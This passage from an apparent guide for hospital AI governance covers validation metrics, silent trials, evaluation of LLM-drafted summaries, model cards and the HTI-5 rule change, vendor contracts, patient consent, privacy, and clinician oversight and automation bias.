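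Suppose the two rows of the table above are two groups of patients in one hospital. The tool satisfies equality of opportunity but not predictive parity. It also fails demographic parity, because it flags 13.5% of the first group and 11.4% of the second. To raise the second group's predictive value to 30% without missing more cases, the hospital would have to cut that group's false alerts from 980 to 380. A higher threshold for that group would remove false alerts, but it would usually remove true ones too, and the sensitivities would then differ. The hospital could avoid this trade-off only with a model that is more accurate for the second group.

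The Boston figures show the same conflict with real patients. Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 35% and a predictive value of 23% among patients under 34, compared with 67% and 14% among those over 69. The model therefore serves younger patients worse on sensitivity but better on predictive value. The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but even the top of that range is well below the older group's 67%. As with triage, a hospital would have good reason to give sensitivity more weight, and to look into why the model misses sepsis in so many younger patients.

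### When cost stood in for need

None of these measures will reveal a problem if the tool predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

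The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

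A hospital that had tested how well the algorithm predicted cost in each group would have found it well calibrated and might have declared it fair. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with measures of health, such as the number of chronic conditions. Epic made a milder version of the same mistake when it used billing codes to identify sepsis. Before calculating anything, a committee should ask what the developer trained the model to predict and how that differs from what the hospital wants to know.

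### Past records, silent trials and pilots

The cheapest test is to run the tool on past records. A hospital can test several years of records in a few days, which gives it enough patients to examine rare conditions and small groups. But past records are tidier than live ones, because staff may have corrected an entry or added a diagnosis days after the tool would have needed it. Test designers can also exclude patients based on information that nobody could have had at the time. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 framework for running models inside the EHR, says silent testing can uncover this error.

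A silent trial shows whether the tool works on live data. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but fell to 0.50 when they ran it silently on new patients in 2020. The model classified every new patient's kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

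The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that a different share had the problem on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main fault was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNGs. Once they converted the images, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The faulty version harmed no children, because the clinicians never saw its output.

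The second trial also shows how results from small groups can mislead. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

Hiding the output also prevents alerts from affecting the tool's measured accuracy. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a visible alert prompts these orders, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct, whether or not the patient was septic. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but their sites already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. This is a reason to run the silent trial before staff depend on a tool.

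Hospitals have no agreed method for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians established about the patients. The international CANAIRI project is preparing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Until it is published, a hospital can write down in advance how long the trial will run, who will verify the cases and what result would stop the purchase.

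The results of a silent trial can be used directly in approving a tool. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how researchers in the NHS ran a chest X-ray tool in "shadow mode", with its output hidden from radiologists. They used the results to choose the tool's settings and to prepare its safety case, the document that explains why the software is safe to use in that hospital.

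But a silent trial can't show whether patients do better, since nobody acts on the output. To find out, the hospital needs a pilot, in which a few wards use the tool for a limited time. A pilot can show that doctors ignore the alerts or that the extra blood tests overwhelm the laboratory. It will seldom be large enough to show an effect on deaths, because two wards might see 100 sepsis patients in a year. Reliably detecting a fall in the sepsis death rate from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 sepsis patients with the tool and as many without it.

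Comparing deaths before and after a launch is unreliable because staffing, seasons and treatment change too. Random allocation is more reliable, and *AI as an intervention* (2025) treats randomised trials as the main way to measure effects on patients, though it notes that they are expensive. *DEPLOYR* suggests a cheaper method for alerts with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 25, patients who score 24 and 25 are much alike, but only those who score 25 trigger an alert. The difference in their outcomes can be used to estimate the alert's effect, though only for patients near the threshold. Few hospitals will have enough of these patients on their own.

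### Stanford's FURM assessments

An accurate alert is of little use if nobody has time to respond to it. Before deploying a tool, Stanford Health Care tries to estimate whether staff will have time to respond. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment it uses, which is required for every AI system proposed for deployment there. FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models.

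The assessment has three stages:

1. *What and why.* Staff define the problem, draw the workflow, and ask whether something simpler than AI would do. They then simulate the tool's usefulness, project its costs and review its ethics. The model need not exist yet.
2. *How.* They work out how to train or test the model on Stanford's data and whether the hospital's systems can run it.
3. *Impact.* They plan how to monitor the tool and measure its effect after launch.

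For the ethics review, staff interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives to find where they want different things from the tool. The final report recommends whether to go ahead. If it recommends against going ahead, staff and the people who proposed the tool discuss what changes might reverse that recommendation.

The most distinctive part is the simulation, in which a program called APLUS combines the model's accuracy with the number of staff available to act on its output and the benefits and costs of each outcome. The measure of benefit depends on the tool. For a tool meant to reduce readmissions, it might be the number of days a patient spends in hospital over the next six months.

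A tool's benefit depends on how many of its alerts staff can assess. Suppose the 10,000 admissions in the first example arrive over a year, and a specialist nurse can assess three alerts a day, or 1,095 a year. The tool raises 1,350. If the nurse takes them in the order they come, about 324 of the 400 true cases it flags get an assessment, so the effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%. A model with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 93% would raise only 1,065 alerts, so the nurse could assess them all and reach 76 more patients with the condition each year. Hiring a second nurse might do the same, and the hospital can compare the costs.

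Two of the first six tools that Stanford assessed moved on to planning and implementation. Callahan and colleagues do not show whether the simulated benefits matched the later results, and a simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how staff will behave. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford still uses the process and requires a case for a tool's value before work starts. The value may be financial or less tangible. For instance, Stanford uses AI scribes because they help doctors attend to their patients better, and it does not expect doctors to see more patients. A hospital without a data science team could still draw the workflow and do the calculation about the nurse on paper.

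### Testing tools that write

Sensitivity doesn't apply to the discharge tool, so reviewers have to compare its drafts with the original notes and count the errors. An *omission* leaves out something the next doctor needs to know, such as that a medicine was stopped. An *invention*, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement the notes don't support. Reviewers should also grade each error by the harm it could do, so that a wrong dose counts for more than a wrong ward number.

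Asgari and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written consultation notes and judged 1.47% of them to be inventions. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The clinicians rated 44% of the inventions and about 17% of the omissions as major. If inventions fell at random across sentences, more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. A hospital should therefore ask for the rate per note as well as per sentence.

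Doctors make mistakes too, so the hospital needs to compare the tool's work with theirs. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues had doctors review AI and human summaries of the same 100 hospital stays. The reviewers rated the two about equally for overall quality, but found an average of 2.9 errors in each AI summary and 1.8 in each human one. A hospital would have missed this difference if it had asked only for an overall rating or counted errors only in the AI summaries.

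The number of drafts reviewers need to read depends on how rare the error is. If they check 200 drafts and find a missing medicine in ten of them (5%), the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%, which may be precise enough for a decision. But suppose, as before, that one draft in 2,000 contains a dangerous medication error. Reviewers who read 200 drafts would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 6,000, which would take 1,500 hours of clinician time at 15 minutes each.

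A random sample of 200 may also include very few patients who used an interpreter, so reviewers should add more of these patients and report their results separately. They should also run some cases through the tool several times, because its drafts can vary even when the notes have not changed.

Some hospitals may want a second AI model to read the drafts. *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges* (Croxford et al., 2025) compared AI graders with clinicians who scored summaries of patients' records. The best grader took about 22 seconds per summary, and its agreement with the clinicians was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that an AI grader can tell better summaries from worse ones on average, but weaker evidence that it can find the rare draft with a dangerous dose. A grader could miss nearly all of those drafts and still agree with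 clinicians on most summaries.

A hospital can test the grader by planting errors. Staff take 100 sound drafts, change a dose or delete an allergy in each, and count how many of the errors the grader finds. Suppose it finds 90, and wrongly flags 5% of untouched drafts. If it then checked 6,000 new drafts containing three dangerous errors, it would flag about 300 drafts, probably including at least two of the three errors. Clinicians could read those 300 in 75 hours. They should also read a random sample of the drafts that the grader passed, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a grader built on the same model as the discharge tool may miss the same kinds of errors that the tool makes.

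A general chatbot is harder to test because staff can ask it anything. Healthcare Innovation reports that Stanford gave its workforce a secure chatbot, watched which requests recurred, and turned some of them into automations. Each automation has a defined task, so reviewers can collect typical cases, decide what a good answer contains, and count the errors as they would for a discharge summary.

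## Vendor disclosure, patient information and privacy

A hospital can measure how often a sepsis alert is right, but it needs the vendor to disclose what data the model was trained on and where recordings of consultations go. The hospital then has to tell clinicians when to distrust the tool, and tell patients how the tool affects them and their data. These are all forms of transparency, but a hospital can inform its clinicians well and still tell patients nothing.

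### A model card, field by field

Vendors usually disclose this information to hospitals in a model card. The table below shows the main fields, with invented entries for a sepsis alert.

| Field | An entry that helps little | An entry the committee can use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funder | "Developed by clinical experts" | The company, a contact, and who paid for the work |
| Output | "Sepsis risk" | A score from 0 to 100 for the chance that the hospital will later bill the stay as sepsis |
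| Intended use | "Supports clinicians" | Prompts ward nurses to call a doctor; adults only |
| Known limits | "Use with clinical judgement" | Not for maternity wards; unreliable before the first blood count |
| Training data and inputs | "Millions of records" | 400,000 stays at six city hospitals, 2018 to 2022; inputs include antibiotic orders |
| Outside validation | "Extensively validated" | A university tested it at two hospitals that supplied no training data |
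| Performance | "AUROC 0.85" | Sensitivity and predictive value at the recommended threshold, with the number of cases in each patient group |
| Monitoring and updates | "Continuously improved" | Quarterly checks; a dated list of what changed in each version |

The output and input fields are the most important to read closely. If a card for Epic's first sepsis model had listed billing codes and antibiotic orders in these fields, a committee could have questioned the published accuracy before running its own tests.

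The funding field can reveal a vendor's incentives. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on US health AI policy, gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payment caused the low approval rate, since a cautious system might refer every doubtful case to a person, but a buyer who knows how the vendor is paid will at least ask whether it did.

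A card contains the vendor's own claims, so the hospital should also ask for the evidence behind them. The US Coalition for Health AI's draft *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) suggests that buyers request this evidence during procurement. One person gathers it and another judges whether it meets each criterion. In a worked example, emergency admissions fell overall after a tool's introduction, but Black patients had more of them after discharge than other groups did. A card with only the overall figure would not have shown this difference. The reviewer marks the fairness criterion as only partly met and asks why the team chose the risk threshold it did.

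For the discharge tool, the hospital would also need fields for which company's language model it runs on, what instructions the vendor gives that model, and how often the tool's drafts omit or invent information.

### HTI-1 and its removal

US vendors of EHR software have had a federal duty to disclose most of what the table lists. ONC, the federal health IT office, runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. But hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, and National Law Review reports that more than 96% use them. ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in late 2023. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

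From January 2025, developers that supplied predictive tools with certified software had to manage each tool's risks and show users 31 "source attributes", such as the tool's funding, intended patients, training data and known risks. They did not have to test the tools, however, so a developer whose model had no outside validation could comply by stating that the information was unavailable. That statement would still have been useful to a committee, which could then insist on a silent trial.

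The duty remains in force until 28 December 2026, when a later rule, HTI-5, ends it. ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and said the model card requirement lacked demonstrated clinical utility. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule, released in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. It still ends the model card requirement, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the removed parts as the display of source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and the risk management requirements. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 notice from the US Government Accountability Office, confirms the December date.

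ONC's case for removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, is that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who buy and govern AI.

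The commenters have the better argument. Low use at the bedside is good evidence that the cards did little for nurses there, but it doesn't measure their value to a committee that reads them once before a purchase. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, which people also read mainly when deciding what to buy. ONC's other safeguards also leave gaps. Many decision-support tools inside EHRs fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the nondiscrimination rule puts duties on hospitals, which may need the vendor's information to carry them out.

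Nonalgorithmic concludes that no federal rule now requires developers to monitor a predictive tool after launch. This is too broad for tools that count as medical devices, but about right for the rest. Hospitals can save the existing cards for every tool in their AI register before 28 December. After that, they will have to obtain the same information by contract.

### What to put in the contract

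Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital also needs terms on changes, audits, data and liability.

The contract should define which changes require notice. Vendors will announce a new version, but they may not mention a different alert threshold or a switch to another company's language model. The hospital might ask for 30 days' notice of all such changes, except urgent security fixes. The notice should go to the tool's named owner, not to a contracts manager, as happened with the discharge tool's update. A vendor that runs one version for all its customers may refuse to keep running an old one. The hospital should at least have the right to turn the tool off while it tests the new version, without paying for that period.

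Audit rights should let the hospital see the vendor's test results and error reports, export its own logs, run its own tests and share the results with other hospitals. Vendors may reasonably want to protect source code and model weights as trade secrets, and a committee seldom needs either. The Michigan researchers, for example, found the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' records. A committee does need to know what exactly the model predicts, where its training data came from, and how it performs for different patient groups. If a vendor considers this information secret too, an independent reviewer could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and report only the conclusions. A hospital that can get neither the information nor a reviewer's conclusions should treat the tool as untested.

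*AI Governance in Health Information Practice* (Stokes and Houser, 2026) recommends that contracts explicitly forbid vendors to train models on patient data without the organisation's authorisation. Its framework adapts US compliance programmes under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and it warns that some vendors retain data to improve their algorithms. A vendor could promise never to train on "patient data" and still train on de-identified transcripts, because HIPAA's limits don't apply to data that meet its de-identification standard. Permission to use data for "improving the service" can also cover training. The ban should therefore name de-identified data and anything derived from them, bind the vendor's subcontractors, and continue after the contract ends. Even with such a ban, the hospital can still authorise training, and it has to decide whether to ask patients first.

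Liability terms divide the cost of a claim between the hospital and the vendor. Suppose the vendor caps its liability at one year's fees, $100,000, and a court awards an injured patient $2 million for a fault in the software. If the patient recovers the full award from the hospital, the hospital can recover only $100,000 from the vendor. Vendors may also include a clause requiring a clinician to review every output, which makes almost any error look like the clinician's fault. A hospital could accept the clause for errors that a reasonable check would catch, and exclude those that a clinician could not have seen, such as the software failing to retrieve a blood result.

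A small hospital buying from a large EHR company may not be able to change the contract. It can join other hospitals in asking for the same terms, leave the AI feature off, or limit its use to work where an error would do little harm.

### What clinicians need to know

ONC's finding about unread cards is a good reason not to give clinicians the vendor's card. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert needs the alert itself to include two or three facts. With the figures from the earlier example, it could read, "About three in ten of these alerts are correct. The tool misses one case in five, so a patient without an alert may still have sepsis." The hospital should take these numbers from its own tests.

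More detailed information can go on a fact sheet one click away, like the one Duke requires. The sheet can give the tool's purpose, the patients it doesn't suit, and whom to call about a fault. Staff also need to hear about updates that change what they see, such as a shorter medication section in the discharge summary.

### Notice or consent for patients

The simplest way to inform patients is a general notice on the hospital's website or in an admission leaflet. It costs little and suits tools that work in the background, such as the bed forecast, but few patients will read it. A notice at the point of use reaches patients when the tool matters to them. For example, a discharge letter might say "Software drafted this letter and Dr Shah checked it", which also informs the family doctor. Asking for consent goes further because it allows patients to refuse, but they can only really do so if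 the hospital has another way to provide the same care.

These options suit different tools. A sepsis alert scans every patient on the ward, including some too ill to discuss it, and a patient who opted out would lose a safeguard. General notice and honest answers to questions seem sufficient, although WHO's experts would like consent to cover machine learning in diagnosis. A chatbot should tell patients that it is software before they type anything. Recording is different because it creates a new and intimate record that the patient's care does not strictly require, as the doctor can always write the note by hand.

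Surveys suggest that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), Platt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 US adults. About 63% said it was "very true" that they would want notification, and only about 5% said it was not true. The survey is weaker evidence of what people would do with a notification.

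In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), about 82% of 103 patients were willing to consent to the recording tool after a basic explanation, but only 55% after a detailed one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. This was a small group in one pilot, but the result suggests that some patients who consent after hearing a hospital's short script would not if they were told more.

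A doctor can't read out a privacy policy in a ten-minute appointment, so the hospital could send the details beforehand and have the doctor mention only what might change the patient's mind: "I'd like to use software that records us and drafts my notes. An outside company keeps the recording for two weeks. If you'd rather not, I'll write them myself." Relatives and interpreters need to agree as well, and some US states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. The doctor should be able to pause the recording if the patient begins to talk about, say, violence at home. A person should enter the patient's answer in the medical record, because if the software adds "patient consented" to every note, the hospital has no evidence that anyone asked.

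"We use AI to improve your care" is true of both the bed forecast and the recording tool, but patients learn nothing about either from it. A separate notice for each of 50 tools wouldn't help, because patients would stop reading. A hospital can test its wording by asking 20 patients after their visit what the software did with their voice and whether they could have refused. If most of them don't know, the hospital should rewrite the notice, even if patients have signed it.

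### A privacy assessment for a recording tool

A privacy impact assessment, which European law calls a data protection impact assessment, traces personal data through a system and records the risks at each step. The hospital should finish it before signing the contract, while it can still change the terms. The answers below are invented examples for a tool that records consultations.

| Question | The vendor's answer | What the assessor should ask next |
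|---|---|---|
| What does it capture? | Audio of the whole consultation | Does it pick up relatives, or a conversation behind a curtain? Does the doctor's phone keep a copy? |
| Where does it go? | To the vendor's cloud, then to another company's language model | Which companies receive it, and in which countries? |
| Who keeps it? | The vendor keeps audio for 14 days and transcripts for 90; the hospital keeps the signed note | Which of the vendor's staff can listen, and does a log show when they do? |
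| Does it train a model? | "Only de-identified data, to improve the service" | Can the hospital refuse and still use the tool? |
| How does the vendor delete it? | Automatically; backups last another 35 days | Do the subcontractors delete their copies too, and who can prove it? |

What doctors tell patients has to match the vendor's answers. Here the audio is kept for up to 49 days (14 plus 35) and the transcript for up to 125, so a doctor who promises that the recording will be gone in two weeks is wrong. The hospital can correct what doctors are given to say or negotiate shorter retention periods.

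The assessor should also ask why the vendor needs to keep anything. Doctors may want the audio to check a doubtful sentence before they sign, which justifies keeping it for a few days. It's harder to see why patients' care requires keeping the transcript for 90 days. Training is the least reversible step on the list, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has learned from it. The hospital should refuse training until it has decided whether to allow it, since it can agree later but can't easily withdraw permission.

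Stokes and Houser propose that a governance committee review inputs, storage locations and audit logs in this way before a documentation tool goes live, along with the risk to the accuracy of the record. Under their plan for failures, if the vendor stores patient data insecurely or an employee pastes it into an unapproved chatbot, the hospital follows its usual HIPAA breach process and may suspend the tool while it investigates. They offer no results from hospitals that have tried the framework. The assessment will go out of date when the vendor changes a subcontractor or adds a feature, so the privacy officer should reopen it when notified of those changes.

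### Where de-identification fails

HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification, though neither makes identification impossible. An organisation can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, or an expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

The classic failure of de-identification is linkage with another dataset. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's record in hospital data that had no names, by matching date of birth, sex and postcode with a voter list. Removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers would block that match, because full birth dates and most postcodes have to go. It works less well for conversations, because a transcript might mention "the head teacher who fell off the stage at prize-giving", which contains no name or number but identifies the patient to people in the town. Recordings are even harder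 to de-identify, because voice prints are among the 18 identifiers.

Software that removes identifiers from transcripts misses some. If 20,000 transcripts contain ten identifiers each and the software finds 99% of them, 2,000 identifiers remain. The hospital should ask for the miss rate on conversations like its own, because software that performs well on typed notes may not recognise a surname misspelled in transcription. It should also treat de-identified transcripts as sensitive by banning attempts to identify patients and limiting who may receive the transcripts.

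### Deleting the evidence of bias

Deleting recordings promptly protects patients, but it can also hide a tool's faults. Suppose the recording tool makes more mistakes with patients who have strong accents. Staff can confirm this only by comparing the notes with the audio, which is no longer available after 49 days. They also need data on patients' accents or first languages, which raises the same conflict with privacy as in the triage example.

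A limited sample would answer most of the privacy objection. The hospital could ask 300 patients, half of them from the groups it is worried about, for separate consent to keep their recordings for 90 days. Its own staff would hold the language data and compare the groups, and the vendor would receive only the error rates. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the committee should also see how many in each group declined.

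## Human oversight at the point of care

Hospitals often answer safety questions about AI by saying that a human stays in the loop. This means somebody will see the output, but that person may be unable to spot an error or do anything about it. A note in a discharge letter that a doctor checked the AI's output should reassure the family doctor only if the check could have caught a mistake.

### What a review needs in order to catch an error

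The reviewer has to see the information an output is based on. Dr Shah can compare a drafted dose with the drug chart, especially if the software links the two. A nurse who sees a sepsis score of 31 can examine the patient but can't check how the model calculated the score.

Checking also takes time. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft notes from speech, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 12 discharges needs 54 minutes. This can be worthwhile because human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK family doctors who use such tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all the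 generated text and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Those who corrected little may have better software or may be reading less carefully.

Oversight also depends on the clinician's skill and authority. A newly qualified doctor may not know that a dose drafted by the system is unusual, or may hesitate to reject a recommendation that senior colleagues follow. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians need to know how the system tends to fail and must be able to continue care safely when it is unavailable.

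A reviewer can meet all these conditions and still add little if the reviewer and the tool make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose a diagnostic tool misdiagnoses 50 of every 1,000 patients, and a doctor working alone misdiagnoses 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only five patients, so the doctor could catch the tool's other 45 errors. If both get the same difficult cases wrong, the doctor might catch none.

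Clinicians and AI models can make the same errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists using it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist dropped a correct diagnosis for the model's incorrect one. Automation bias was therefore rare in this trial, but the pathologists were a weak safeguard against the model's errors.

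### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice from software, which is the error most experiments test. It can also lead a clinician to miss a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a nurse assumes that a patient without a sepsis alert can't have sepsis.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge what had caused patients' respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a model with a deliberate systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points. When the researchers added image-based explanations to the biased predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead, but the difference could be due to chance. On these figures, a tool would lower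 accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions resembled those of the biased model.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice.

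Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. The training was not enough to stop flawed advice from lowering scores, though the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

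Citations should make an AI tool's answers easier to check, but they can also mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

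The format of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gained little and were the most likely to adopt a wrong first choice. However, the step-by-step output was correct more often than the list's first choice (80% against 65%), and in cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. In another experiment, reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation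 raised it only to 88.5%.

According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which helps to explain these mixed results. Linking each sentence of a discharge summary to the relevant note makes checking easy, but a coloured patch on a scan often doesn't, because the radiologist still has to work out what the patch shows.

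### When the team does worse than the machine

Reviewers need to catch errors without rejecting correct output. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 study in which 50 US physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

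*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI system outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. The researchers attributed this to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

Redesigning how people and software work together can narrow the gap. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases as Goh's team, but their version of GPT-4 compared its analysis with the clinician's and listed the disagreements. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different.

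Combining AI and clinician judgement is sometimes more accurate than using either alone. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the AI's accuracy averaged 97%. Senior clinicians scored 96.8% on their own, and combining their judgement with the AI's raised this to 98.1% on outside data. A formula gave equal weight to the AI's probability and the clinician's confidence, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. The gain was small and came from a narrow yes-or-no task.

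*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In a 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used this evidence to argue that once AI is consistently better at a task, human correction is likely to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of the four have financial interests in AI companies, and that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulations.

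The essay's argument is serious for narrow tasks with clear answers, and it is likely to become stronger, since GPT-4 was an old model by 2026 and newer ones are more capable. But in written cases, someone has already examined the patient and selected the facts. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, while a reviewer who makes a tool slightly less accurate overall might still be worth having if they stop the rare fatal dose. A hospital should therefore measure which errors its reviewers catch and which they introduce.

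Evidence from real care is scarcer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a language model in their record system. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed in 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. A panel examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed only 195 in full. The panel considered their decision to follow or depart from the advice unjustified in 716 cases. A hospital that monitors only for automation bias would not detect clinicians disregarding appropriate advice.

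### Do clinicians lose their skills?

Clinicians who rely on AI for years might become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The AI may not be the only cause. Venet Osmani notes in expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier.

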